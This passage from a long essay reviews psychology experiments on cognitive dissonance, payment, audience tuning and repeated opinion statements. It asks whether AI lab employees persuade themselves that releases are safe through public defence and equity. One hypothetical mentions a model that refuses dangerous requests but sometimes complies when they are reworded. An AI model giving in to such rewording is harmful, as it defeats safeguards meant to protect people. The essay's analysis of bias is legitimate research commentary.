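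More reanalyses are likely. Vaidis and Sleegers initially released a third of their data and promised the rest by early 2028. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a plan to use the data from 18 countries to test whether the effects depend on how people define themselves and how individualistic their culture is. FORRT's chapter, which Vaidis co-wrote, does not treat the theory as refuted. It recommends that researchers either adapt induced compliance to present conditions and test the new version in preregistered studies, or use other methods.

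### What could explain the remaining effect

The difference of about half a point between the essay writers and the neutral group might be due to experimenter demand, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. The experimenters can't have caused it by treating the two free-choice groups differently, because they didn't know which essay each student was writing. Both groups also read about the committee and answered the same question about fees. Vaidis and Sleegers excluded anyone whose comments showed that they had guessed the study's purpose.

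The students still knew what they had written, though, and they answered the question about fees immediately afterwards on the same computer. Some may have partly guessed the purpose without mentioning it. Festinger and Carlsmith's older method made this less likely, because their students gave their opinions to someone who seemed to have no connection with the experiment. A replication of the same size with a separate interviewer would be a fairer test of whether students were giving the answer they thought was expected.

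A wish to look consistent seems a weaker explanation, because the students under instruction had an excuse for what they wrote and still reported just as much change. The other students had an excuse too, since the task called for arguments on one side whatever the writer thought. Any student could write three good arguments and still oppose the increase without looking like a hypocrite. A researcher on a podcast lacks that excuse because her listeners assume she means what she says. She therefore has a stronger motive to look consistent, so both real and merely reported change could be larger in her case.

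The clash between essay and opinion could also have caused dissonance, whether or not students felt free to choose. Vaidis and Sleegers consider this possible, since both groups that argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the neutral group. But if discomfort drove the change, the most uncomfortable students should have changed the most, and among those who freely argued for the increase, students who reported more discomfort or conflict ended up less favorable to it. When Vaidis and Sleegers controlled for conflict, the gap between this group and the neutral one grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points, although it should have shrunk if conflict were the cause. The explanation could still hold if students who had already changed their minds felt relieved by the time they answered the questions about their feelings.

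Perhaps the simplest explanation is that students thought of some reasons for higher fees and found them convincing. Vaidis and Sleegers say their experiment can't rule this out. It would fit the finding that choice had no effect, since a good argument is equally good whether or not a student volunteered to look for it. It would also fit Janis and King's results.

The replication lacks Janis and King's comparison group, since no students read three paragraphs in favor of higher fees that someone else had written. Such readers might have shifted by the same half point, which would mean that the change came from exposure to arguments they had neglected and that writing the arguments added nothing. In the 1950s, speakers did change more than people who heard or read the same case, but nobody appears to have repeated that comparison on the scale of the 39 laboratories. The distinction matters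 when studying a lab's spokesperson, because colleagues who never speak in public still read the company's arguments. If exposure were enough, their views would shift along with hers, and comparing her with them would hide the effect.

An effect of this size would change risk estimates noticeably but not dramatically. If estimates within a lab had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a *d* of 0.26 would correspond to about 4 points, such as a move from 20% to 16%. The effect on staff could be smaller, since they already know the arguments and seldom start out so firmly opposed to what they defend, or larger, since a researcher may prepare for hours and repeat her case for years. The experiment does not show how long the change lasts, because the students gave their final answer within minutes of finishing the essay.

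## Experiments on payment, and what they imply for highly paid researchers

Dissonance theory predicts that a very well paid spokesperson is less likely than a badly paid one to end up believing what she says, because her pay already explains why she said it. This prediction seems odd when applied to staff at frontier AI labs, who earn far more than the students in these experiments did, because many people suspect that the money biases them.

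### Why higher pay should cause less change

Insufficient justification compares people who start with the same view and make the same statement against it. In the earlier example, Ana's doubts had a weight of 4 and her reasons for speaking a weight of 1. If the company also offers her a fee of weight *p*, Festinger and Carlsmith's ratio becomes

4 / (4 + 1 + *p*).

A fee of weight 3 lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.5, and one of weight 15 lowers it to 0.2. Each further increase of the same size lowers the ratio by less, so going from 15 to 18 only brings it down to 0.17.

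If Ana would refuse any fee below 3, a fee of 3 leaves her with the most discomfort, because for less she would refuse and have nothing to explain. An employer who wanted staff to believe their own statements should therefore pay them the least they would accept. Incentive theory, the main rival in the 1960s, led to the more obvious prediction that larger rewards cause more change, because people argue harder for them and come to associate the position with the reward.

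### Experiments in which pay had opposite effects

Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 results fit the dissonance prediction, but in 1965 Milton Rosenberg found that attitudes changed more when the pay was higher. Carlsmith, Collins and Helmreich (1966) produced both results in one experiment. They paid male high school students 50 cents, $1.50 or $5 to describe a dull task as fun. The smallest payments had the most effect on the attitudes of the half who said so face to face, as in the 1959 experiment, while the largest payments had the most effect on the half who wrote it in an anonymous essay.

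Carlsmith and his colleagues argued that such an essay may cause no dissonance, because students see being able to argue the other side as a sign of an open mind. Rosenberg replied that essay writers have to think up and rehearse more arguments than people who tell a simple lie. The disagreement matters for a podcast guest, who speaks to someone directly but also thinks up arguments for an hour or more.

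Helmreich and Collins (1968), in *Studies in Forced Compliance*, removed this difference by giving everyone the same speaking task. Of the older experiments, theirs is the most like a podcast. They recruited 66 male students at the University of Texas who strongly opposed government control of family size, and paid them 50 cents or $2.50 to record arguments for it. Each student got a card with four arguments and could add his own. Some made an anonymous audio tape. Others gave their name, hometown and major on video, for a psychology class to watch, and promised not to tell anyone their real opinion until the end of the semester. Each student in a third group also made the video, but then recorded a second one explaining why he had made the first.

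Among students who could not explain themselves, those paid 50 cents averaged about 19 on a scale from 0 to 30, above the neutral point of 15. Those paid $2.50 averaged about 11 points lower. The gap was about 7 points among students who made the second video. Among those who made the anonymous tape, the better-paid students changed slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

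The 11-point gap corresponds to a *d* of about 1.5, which is too large to take at face value with 11 students per group. Helmreich and Collins mention five earlier attempts to find the effect with public essays, all of which failed. Three students refused to make the video they could not take back when offered 50 cents, while nobody refused when offered $2.50. As in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the low-paid group may have lost some of its most stubborn members.

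Linder, Cooper and Jones thought the effect of pay depended on whether people felt they had a choice. In the two experiments in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (1967), lower pay changed attitudes more when people felt free to refuse, and higher pay changed them more when they did not. They suspected that Rosenberg had accidentally left his participants little freedom. When they copied his procedure closely, they got his result, and when they made refusing a real option, the result reversed. For lower pay to have the larger effect, people must be free to refuse after they hear the amount, because someone who agrees first and learns the amount later cannot explain the decision by it.

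In an experiment with 108 women, Calder and colleagues (*Attitude change and attitude attribution*, 1973) found that pay affected attitude change only if telling someone that a dull task was interesting had unpleasant consequences. When it did, lower pay caused more change among women who had a choice, and higher pay caused more among those who had none.

The idea that choice reconciles the pay experiments is in doubt, because Vaidis and Sleegers found no effect of choice across 39 laboratories. They did not vary pay, and nobody appears to have tested the payment effect on a similar scale.

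### Commissions for advice

All of these experiments measure how pay affects people who make a given statement. Outside the laboratory, money also affects whether they make it. Suppose a bonus raises the share of staff willing to defend a release from 10% to 90% and halves the average shift in opinion among those who do, from 8 percentage points to 4. The average shift across all staff then rises from 0.8 points to 3.6. High pay could therefore make a company's staff more biased even if insufficient justification is entirely correct.

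Economists' experiments on advice come closer to measuring this total effect. In Chen and Gesche's *Persistent bias in advice-giving* (2017), advisers knew the possible earnings and probabilities of three gambles and recommended one to a client who knew neither. The riskiest gamble was a poor choice for anyone who did not enjoy risk. More than half of the advisers offered a small bonus for recommending it did so, compared with almost none in a control group, according to the two economists' summary for LSE Business Review.

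Next, the advisers chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus. Slightly under 10% of the control group took the riskiest one, and advisers who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to take it. Finally, they advised a second client, again without a bonus. This time 30% of the advisers who had earlier been offered the bonus recommended the riskiest gamble, and almost nobody in the control group did.

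Chen and Gesche attribute this to self-image. If an adviser recommends the risky gamble for a bonus and drops it once the bonus is gone, she has shown herself that she can be bought. She can avoid that conclusion by deciding that the gamble was a good one all along. Schlenker and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for payments that look like bribes, but in theirs the participants worried about what other people would think.

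The bonus should have been enough to explain the first recommendation, so on a simple reading of insufficient justification, the advisers should have kept their own preferences. A defender of dissonance theory could answer that the bonus was small, and that small payments are the ones that cause change. Chen and Gesche cannot rule this out, because they compared a bonus with no bonus, not a small bonus with a large one. They do show that an incentive can distort judgement after it is gone. But the distortion did not last for many of the advisers, since the share recommending the riskiest gamble fell from over half to 30%.

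### When the adviser learns of the commission

Advisers are less biased if they judge the product before they know which recommendation pays. Gneezy and colleagues found this in 2020, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested it with more than 9,000 people. Each adviser recommended one of two five-ball urns to a client, who then chose an urn and drew one ball from it. Urn A had three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, for an average of $1.20. Urn B had either two or four $2 balls, with equal probability. The adviser saw one ball from urn B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever urn carried the commission.

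If the ball from B is worthless, the chance that B is the good urn drops from one half to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25,

and its average value drops to $1.00. An adviser with a commission on B can then earn 15 cents by recommending an urn that is worth 20 cents less to the client. She is more likely to recommend A if she saw the ball before learning about the commission. The order made no difference when the ball and the commission favoured the same urn.

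Saccardo and Serra-Garcia think people focus more on evidence that comes first. An adviser who already knows what she wants the ball to show can give it less weight. Advisers whose ball conflicted with their commission did hold beliefs closer to the original 50%, almost as if they had not seen the ball. Some people seek this freedom. When the choice of order cost money, 41% paid to see the commission first and 30% paid to see the ball first. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first recommended the urn with the commission about 20 percentage points more often than those who saw the ball first. This gap vanished among advisers who got the opposite order, so wanting to be impartial did not protect people who saw the commission first.

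An AI lab employee almost always knows about the incentive before she sees the evidence. She receives her shares when she joins, so she is already a shareholder when she reads a new model's test results. The main exception is a judgement she made before she was hired, such as one in an old blog post about how much risk a lab should accept.

### What labs pay for

Accounts for OpenAI's UK arm show staff costs of £258 million in 2025 for an average of 110 people, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). About two thirds of this was in shares, at £168 million, compared with £87 million in salaries (BriefTea, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*). The average cost per person was £1.1 million the year before. AI researchers got the largest packages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026),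 a Chinese report on the same figures. Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, or at least $1.2 million a year (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*).

Almost none of this pay is for a particular statement. Ana's lab presumably does not pay her a fee for going on a podcast, and she would get the same salary if she declined. Her salary explains why she works there better than it explains why she gave the interview. She may be closer to the student in the old experiments who got 50 cents than to the one who got $2.50, since she speaks freely, under her own name and on video, for no extra money. But if a policy chief's job description includes testifying, her salary does pay for the testimony. Insufficient justification therefore implies more attitude change in researchers who volunteer than in professional spokespeople, even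 if both earn millions.

Equity works differently because its value depends on how the company does. Suppose Ana owns shares worth $5 million. If an excellent interview raised the company's value by a thousandth of a percent, she would gain $50, which gives her little reason to lie about whether the release was safe. But if the company delayed its next model for safety reasons and lost a fifth of its value, she would lose $1 million on paper, which gives her a strong reason to hope that the release was safe. That hope could bias her even if she never spoke in public. If it also affects which arguments she looks for when preparing for the interview, self-persuasion would add to the bias.

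Many employees would say that they speak for the mission, not the money. Anthropic defines its public benefit purpose as responsible AI development "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned stock market listing. If Ana believes she gave her interview for that purpose, her pay does little to justify it, however high it is. The mission also gives her a reason for speaking, which should lower her discomfort, but only if she can think both that the release was a mistake and that defending it still served the mission. Otherwise, she can use the mission as her reason only if she believes that the release was right.

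### The dispute over equity

Anthropic employees and their critics have argued online about whether the employees' shares bias them. One critic thought that people who shape or evaluate a model should not stand to lose a fortune if they conclude that it is unsafe. An employee with shares replied that he does not notice the money influencing him when he argues internally for costly safety measures. He thought that his friends, his status and his wish not to offend colleagues biased him far more. Others answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and that social pressure is a reason to take precautions against both social and financial bias.

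The employee's report about his own mind is weak evidence. If Chen and Gesche are right, an adviser biased by money repeats the biased advice with a clear conscience, so she wouldn't notice the bias either. His claim about social pressure is more plausible, but even if social pressure biases him more than money does, the financial bias could still be large.

Another employee, who had recently joined, agreed that the conflict of interest was real but planned to take the shares anyway, at least for now. His reasons included donations, his family and the freedom to change careers. He also pointed out that a cash salary can discourage people from making trouble. Some participants saw an advantage in owning shares, since an employee who argues for a costly delay is more credible to colleagues if she would lose money too.

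Giving the shares away doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee described a scheme in which the company matches donations by relatively early staff three to one, for up to half of their equity. If the company matches in shares, a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million for charity, and a 20% fall in the share price costs the charities $800,000. The donor no longer gains personally, but someone who cares a lot about those charities might have more reason than before to want the company to succeed.

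Anthropic treats financial interest as a possible source of bias in one part of its governance. Its registration statement describes the trust that can elect most of its directors as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". The company doesn't require the staff who assess its models to be financially disinterested.

### Which prediction fits the labs better

High pay probably doesn't protect lab staff from self-persuasion. Pay has a protective effect only when it explains why someone made a particular statement, and most lab pay doesn't. The evidence for this effect also comes from small experiments that paid up to $20, and the later account of when the effect should occur has not held up well.

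The advice experiments resemble the labs more closely, because the incentive favours one side, the adviser knows about it beforehand, and her advice affects people who know less. They are a reason to expect that equity makes staff somewhat more favourable to releases and scaling. But the advisers spent only a few minutes judging unfamiliar gambles for strangers, so the size of the effect in a lab is unknown. How much of it would come from speaking in public is even less certain, because Chen and Gesche had no comparison group of advisers who got a bonus without having to recommend anything.

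Share sales offer one way to compare these explanations. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion. If owning shares directly lowers people's risk estimates, those who sell most of their shares should then raise their estimates, whether or not they speak in public. If people have talked themselves into a view and want to see themselves as honest, those who defended the company in public should keep their low estimates even after selling. This would not be a clean experiment, because people choose when to sell and some may sell because they have become worried. It would still be better evidence than either side in the online dispute has offered.

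## Experiments on fitting a message to an audience

In the experiments on pay and choice, the experimenter decided which side people argued. Nobody assigns a podcast guest a side, but she usually has some idea of what the host thinks, and she may describe the same facts differently to an enthusiast than to a critic. Psychologists call this audience tuning. It seems to affect what speakers later remember, so it may also affect how they judge a risk when they rely partly on memory.

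### The standard experiment

Higgins and Rholes published the first experiment of this kind in 1978, and most later ones follow its design. Participants read a short essay about a man named Michael, whose behaviour they could like or dislike. *Shared Reality: From Sharing-Is-Believing to Merging Minds*, a review by Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), quotes a passage in which Michael hardly ever changes his mind once it is made up, even when he probably should. A reader could call this persistent or stubborn. The experimenter then mentions in passing whether the listener, who knows Michael, likes him. The participant writes a description of Michael without using his name, so that the listener can pick him out of a group. Participants tend to describe Michael as persistent if the listener likes him and as stubborn if the listener doesn't.

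Later, the experimenter asks the participant to reproduce the original essay as exactly as possible. The recalled version tends to lean the same way as the message, which is called the saying-is-believing effect. The main outcome is the tone of the recalled essay, which coders usually score from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). Some studies also ask for an impression of the person. In the 1978 study, the effect was present even when participants first tried to recall the essay two weeks later. Some later studies wait only ten minutes.

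Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, preferred to measure recall rather than opinion because people can more easily correct an opinion than a memory if they suspect bias. They cite a 2002 study by Todorov, who explicitly told some participants to describe the person in line with the listener's view. Those participants' impressions no longer shifted, but their memories still did. By analogy, a researcher whose communications team told her to stress the safeguards might correct for that instruction when giving her opinion, but still remember the test results as better than they were.

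In the 1978 experiment, people who knew the listener's opinion and expected to write a message, but never wrote one, did not show the effect. The debaters, however, changed their beliefs before they spoke, perhaps because they had already been thinking up arguments.

### Listeners who change the speaker's memory

The 2005 experiments tested whether the effect depends on how the listener responds. In the first, 65 students at the University of Cologne described Michael to a supposed student called Armin. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told half of them that Armin had recognized Michael from the description and the other half that he had not. Then everyone tried to recall the essay.

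Among students who heard that they had succeeded, those who thought Armin liked Michael produced recalls with an average tone of 0.84, compared with −0.63 among those who thought Armin disliked him (*d* = 1.23). After a failure, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, which did not differ reliably. The students had written their messages before they heard the result, so the wording alone can't explain the difference between success and failure. Perhaps those who failed decided that they had described Michael badly. Because of this possibility, Echterhoff and colleagues varied the listener in their next experiment. Speakers also tuned their messages to listeners outside their own group, but their memories shifted only when the listener belonged to the group.

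The speaker's reason for tuning the message also seems to matter. In experiments from 2008, some participants only had to help the listener identify the person described, some could earn money by matching the listener's view, and others exaggerated for entertainment. The table shows the difference in tone between participants whose listener liked the person described and those whose listener did not, calculated from averages in the review by Higgins and colleagues.

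| Speaker's goal | Difference in the messages | Difference in later recall |
|---|---|---|
| Help the listener identify the person | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| Earn money | 4.2 | −0.01 |
| Entertain | 8.4 | 0.02 |

The people who slanted their messages most showed no bias in their memory. This result is hard to explain if repeating a slanted description is enough to change what people remember. The shared-reality account fits better, since people who slant a description for money or fun aren't trying to find out what the person they're describing is really like.

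The result for money also fits insufficient justification, but dissonance theory less easily explains the effect of the listener's group. In several studies, German students writing to a Turkish student tuned their messages as usual, but their memories showed no bias toward what they had written. If discomfort caused the effect, pleasing someone they felt less close to should have changed them more. According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), these students reported a more active effort to adapt than students writing to a German did, which suggests they were being polite.

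Listeners from another group can still affect a speaker's memory if they seem to know the subject. In Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins's *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (2017), speakers' memories again leaned toward a Turkish listener's opinion when it was about a Turkish person, or when three Turkish listeners shared the same opinion. When speakers actually produced a message for listeners who were both knowledgeable and unanimous, their memories leaned as much as they did with listeners from their own group.

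Echterhoff, Lang and colleagues (2009), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory: The Role of Audience Status in Sharing Reality*, had students describe an employee to either a student temp or a member of the company's board. The students adapted their messages to both audiences, but only the temp's opinion affected their memory of the employee. They trusted the temp more, although the board member presumably knew more about judging employees.

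### Two listeners, groups and screens

Lab staff often speak to people who disagree with one another. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) had 151 Columbia University students describe a man named James to one reader who liked him and another who disliked him. The students adjusted each message to suit its reader's opinion. They then learned that one reader had recognized James from the message and the other had not.

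The students' recall of the essay leaned toward the view of the listener who had recognized James. Its average tone was 0.66 when the listener who liked James had recognized him and −0.01 when the other listener had, a *d* of about 0.43. The order of the messages made no clear difference. When 109 of the students tried to recall the essay again a week later, the effect was gone.

How much students slanted their message to the successful listener did not explain the bias in their recall, so it is not clear that saying something changed their memories. They may have reasoned that a listener who recognized James from a short description probably knew him well, and taken that listener's opinion as evidence about him. That would be closer to learning from a source they trusted than to self-persuasion. The experiment had no condition in which students heard the same news about someone else's messages,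 which could have separated the two explanations.

A speaker with a larger audience has to decide whose opinion to fit. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, recruited 57 students in Japan and analysed data from 51. Each wrote an email about a laptop to a supposed audience of six other students, who had rated the laptop well or badly. Half read notes suggesting the six had much in common, and the other half read notes suggesting they did not.

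In Liang and colleagues' experiment with 51 people, the audience's opinion by itself had no clear effect on the messages. Participants tuned their messages to that opinion, and later formed impressions that matched, only if they saw the six audience members as a unified group and trusted their judgement. Their recall didn't shift. Todorov found the reverse, a shift in memory but not in impressions. A pattern that depends on three conditions at once is fragile in a sample this small. Trust was measured only at the end, so some participants may have come to trust the group because they had already adopted its view.

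A group of six students is still much smaller than a podcast's audience of thousands. Someone speaking to that many strangers may instead fit her message to the host or to the listeners whose comments she reads.

Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*, had seventy students in Tianjin describe one person to a listener by typing online and another by talking face to face. Recall was further from neutral after typing when the listener disliked the person, but after talking when the listener liked the person. Yin and Liu conclude that online communication encourages negative information.

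But their scores give little reason to think that the medium changed the strength of the listener's influence. Assuming nearly everyone's recall leaned the listener's way, the gap between the two groups was about 3.9 points online and 4.0 face to face. Talking seems to have made everyone's recall more positive, which moved one group away from zero and the other toward it. The face-to-face condition also differed in other ways, since the listener could show agreement by gesture and participants expected to rate each other afterwards. So the experiment doesn't show whether researchers are less likely to persuade themselves when they post online than when they speak in a studio.

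### How well the effect has been replicated

Researchers have found the effect many times since 1978 in the United States, Germany and China, using descriptions of small groups, filmed behaviour and retellings of an incident that participants had witnessed. Many effects in social psychology have a weaker record. However, Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators ran a large share of the experiments, and there appears to be no preregistered replication or test across many laboratories. The effect of free choice in induced compliance also had decades of support before the test in 39 laboratories failed to find it.

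The size of the effect varies suspiciously between studies. For their 2005 experiment, Echterhoff and colleagues expected a *d* of about 1.2, based on earlier studies, and got almost exactly that. Pinelli and colleagues planned for the smallest effect in their selection of earlier work, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.55, and found slightly less. Their essay included some clearly good and clearly bad behaviour, which may have left less room for interpretation. The difference in recall that Yin and Liu report implies a *d* of more than 5, so large that the two groups would hardly overlap. An offhand remark about whether someone likes a stranger is unlikely to have such a large effect.

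The *d* of 0.43 is probably the best guide, though it is one result from one university. It also comes from comparing listeners who influence participants in opposite directions, so one listener might account for only half of it. Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 of their 187 students, some because they didn't believe that the listeners were real. Excluding the doubters is reasonable, since people can't share a view with someone they think is invented, but it may make the effect look larger than it would be among more suspicious people.

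### Friendly hosts and hostile legislators

If the effect occurs in lab staff at all, a talk to colleagues or a conversation with a friendly host should affect a speaker more than testimony to hostile legislators. Colleagues belong to her group, often agree with one another, and know the subject. She trusts them and can see that they have understood her. At a hearing, she may soften her message a great deal out of politeness or caution, but that resembles the tuning for reward or courtesy that left memory unchanged. A legislator who rejects her account might weaken the effect further, though the listeners who failed in the experiments only picked the wrong person and did not tell the speaker that she was wrong.

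An employee's trust in her audience is a better guide to its influence on her than her admiration for it. The experiment with the board member suggests that a respected colleague of her own rank could influence her more than the chief executive could. Legislators could also have an effect if they all agree and are discussing something they know better than she does, such as how a military agency works. A hostile hearing protects her only from the effect of fitting her message to the audience, since she still has to think up arguments beforehand.

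A friendly interview host who fears AI may pull an employee away from her company's position. Colleagues who support the release are the audience most likely to strengthen her support for it, and she talks to them even if she never gives an interview. Wagner and Echterhoff said in a 2024 conference talk that such influences on memory can arise without anyone intending or noticing them.

The largest difference between these experiments and the AI labs is that participants had no opinion of Michael before they read about him. They had only a few ambiguous paragraphs, while the listener knew him personally, so relying on the listener made some sense. But a researcher who has thought about AI policy for ten years often knows more than the host. In an experiment that Echterhoff and colleagues describe, the experimenters shook some participants' confidence in their social judgement and boosted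 that of others, and only those whose confidence had been shaken showed a link between their message and their later recall.

Researchers have only recently begun to study speakers who already have a view. FOR 2812's *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, a German project plan, predicts that the effect will be weaker in people who are confident in their prior judgement. If so, one pleasant interview should do little to change a settled opinion about whether labs should keep scaling.

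Some experiments from the 1950s used topics closer to policy, though they too tested memory. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe one in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, supposedly to prepare a speech for a contest. A week later, they remembered more of the arguments that suited the contest's sponsor. A researcher preparing for a friendly podcast might likewise remember the host's favourite arguments and forget some of the others, even if her overall opinion stays the same.

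New test results are more like the essay about Michael than a long-held opinion is. Suppose a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests but sometimes complies when the tester rewords them. Ana could fairly tell an optimistic host that the safeguards mostly worked, or a worried one that they sometimes failed when requests were reworded. If she later estimates the risk from memory, the version she told may affect how many failures she remembers. But unlike the participants, she can reread the report.

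## Experiments on defending and repeating a view already held

A researcher who already supports a release could still come to see it differently after defending it. She might start out thinking the release was reasonable and end up thinking it was plainly right. Her opinion might also stay the same while her doubts faded, or while new evidence became less likely to change her mind. Psychologists describe these as changes in extremity, certainty and resistance, respectively.

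The extremity of an attitude is its distance from the middle of the scale. *Real or Artifact?* (Norris, 2011) gives the example of a seven-point scale, where 3 and 5 are equally extreme and 6 is more extreme than both. Extremity makes sense for a question such as whether the release was right, which has a neutral answer. It is harder to apply to a risk estimate, since 50% is hardly a neutral answer to how likely a release is to cause serious harm. To measure certainty, researchers usually ask people how sure they are. Resistance is harder to measure because researchers must attack the view and see whether people who defended it beforehand change their view less than people who didn't.

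Certainty matters even when an estimate doesn't move. Suppose a researcher thinks that 10% of releases like her lab's cause serious harm, and is as sure of this as someone who had watched 20 such releases and seen harm in 2. Five more releases follow, and 3 of them cause harm. Her estimate should rise to

(2 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 20%.

If years of interviews have made her as sure as someone who had watched 100 releases and seen harm in 10, the same news raises it only to

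(10 + 3) / (100 + 5) ≈ 12%.

A survey taken before the bad news would have found 10% in both cases.

### Arguments people think of themselves

People seem to overrate arguments that they came up with. In 1968, Greenwald and Albert assigned students a side on a question about college education. Each student improvised arguments for that side, then studied arguments that another student had improvised for the other. Afterward, the students leaned toward their assigned side, remembered their own arguments better, and thought them more original. Better quality can't easily explain this, because students from the same pool wrote both sets. These students weren't defending settled views, but the same preference could make people who defend a sincere view surer of it, since they would remember and like their own arguments best.

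The effect may also depend on whom people are trying to convince. Briñol and colleagues asked people to think up arguments to persuade either themselves or someone else. Trying to persuade themselves had a larger effect on people's own views when they disagreed with the position, while trying to persuade someone else had a larger effect when they already agreed with it. The proposed reason is effort, since people expect to work harder to convince themselves of something they reject, and harder to convince others of something they themselves accept.

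A podcast guest who believes in her lab is usually arguing for her own view to other people, the combination that strengthened existing views more. But if the effect comes from the effort of thinking up arguments, her twentieth interview should affect her less than her first, because she already has her answers ready. Thinking up one's own arguments also isn't always more persuasive than being given them. In *Self-persuasion as marketing technique*, its advantage depended on how much people cared about the behaviour.

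### Public commitment

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) tested whether people resist group pressure better once they have written down an answer. Participants judged the lengths of lines while others gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own judgement went along with the group much less often than those who had not. It made little difference whether they signed the sheet and handed it in or left it unsigned and expected to throw it away. Settling on an answer therefore seems to have mattered more than telling anyone.

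The participants in that experiment were right to stick to their answers, because the group was wrong. Commitment can protect good judgements as well as bad ones. A lab employee who has publicly said she would oppose a certain kind of release should be harder to talk out of opposing it. Commitment may also explain why having to justify a judgement seems to help people more before they have taken a position than after.

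Charles Kiesler studied commitment in people who already believed what they said. He and Sakumura ran a 1966 experiment in which students recorded a speech that matched their own opinion, for either $1 or $5, and then faced an attack on that opinion. Making the recording did not noticeably change their opinions. But students paid $1 changed their opinions less after the attack than students paid $5. Researchers who give unpaid interviews are again closer to the low-paid group.

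In a 1971 field experiment, Kiesler and his colleagues asked some women who favoured wider access to birth control information to sign a petition for it. Some of the women later received a leaflet attacking that position. Those who had signed and then read the attack were the most willing to volunteer for the cause. By analogy, a harsh reply to a researcher's post defending one of her employer's releases might make her more willing to defend the next one. Both experiments are small by current standards, and neither appears to have had a large replication.

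An audience seems to matter more when people talk about themselves. Dianne Tice (1992) asked students to present themselves as having a trait such as being outgoing. Some did this in front of someone who knew who they were, while others spoke anonymously into a tape recorder. The students with an audience later described themselves as having more of the trait, and in one experiment they also showed more of it around a stranger. The change was larger when they felt they had a choice, drew on episodes from their own lives, and expected to meet the audience again. In *Reflected Appraisal Through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*, Wallace and Tice use "reflected appraisal" to describe how people's views of themselves depend on how they think others see them.

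A regular podcast guest often meets all of Tice's conditions. But she would internalize an image of herself from the interview, perhaps as someone who stays calm about AI risk, rather than a belief about a particular release. That image might still affect how she interprets the next set of test results.

### Stating the same opinion again

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, tested whether merely repeating an opinion makes it more extreme. They showed 61 students the names of political issues, such as nuclear power, and gave them about nine seconds to say aloud how they felt. Issues came up one, three or five times. The students then rated these issues, and some they had not yet discussed, on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers are 14 points from the middle. Ratings averaged 7.98 points from the middle for issues they had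 not discussed and 9.08 for those they had discussed five times. The issues each student repeated were chosen at random, so stronger initial opinions are unlikely to explain the difference.

Students also tended to justify their answers less as they repeated them, although the trend was not quite statistically significant. Downing and colleagues suspect that people drop their caveats and then learn to associate the issue with the simpler answer. A researcher's first answer about a release might include two or three caveats, and her twentieth might include none.

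In another of their experiments, 150 students answered in writing. Repetition made opinions more extreme among students who had to circle one of two words, such as "good" or "bad", but not among those who marked a point on a nine-point scale, though the difference between the two formats was only marginally significant. The second group may have remembered roughly which number they had chosen and stuck to it. If so, a researcher who always tells interviewers that she puts the risk at 10% might drift less than one who always says that the release was safe.

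Some of the effect may come from how people use rating scales. In a third experiment, Downing and colleagues had students repeatedly name the colours of Chinese characters shown in shades from red to blue. The students later rated the characters they had seen more often as closer to pure red or pure blue. In two follow-up experiments by Norris, repetition made people more confident. It made their judgements more extreme on a numbered scale but not on a scale of colour shades. Apparently some people chose a number nearer the end because they felt surer rather than because they remembered a purer colour. Norris also found some support for a real change in judgement, but the gain in confidence was more consistent.

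Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, studied repetition among people who agree with each other. In their first experiment, 35 groups of four students discussed five issues on which the group agreed. The students met in changing pairs, and a fixed schedule set how often each one stated an opinion and heard someone else's. Each time a student stated an opinion, their final rating moved about 0.09 points further from the middle of a 29-point scale, so six statements would add about half a point. Each time a student heard someone else's opinion, the rating moved by 0.05 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects is too small to show that speaking matters more than listening.

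The second experiment gives better evidence of a difference. In 44 groups of three, students talked fairly freely for 16 minutes. Each opinion a student stated was associated with a shift of 0.29 points, while hearing others had no detectable effect. However, the students partly chose how often to speak, so those who were becoming more enthusiastic about an issue may have brought it up more.

In half of these groups, Brauer and colleagues told one member to repeat the others' arguments, and in the rest they told everyone to avoid doing so. The shift per statement was 0.44 points in the groups told to repeat arguments and 0.14 in the groups told to avoid it, where it could again be due to chance. The difference became clearly significant only after they excluded one group that had almost nothing to say about any issue. They think the most likely explanation is that people feel validated when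 others pick up their arguments.

A podcast host who approvingly sums up what the guest has just said might have the same effect, and so might colleagues who quote her in meetings. The groups contained almost no disagreement, so it is unclear whether a hostile host who repeats her argument to attack it would affect her the same way.

### Hearing the same statement again

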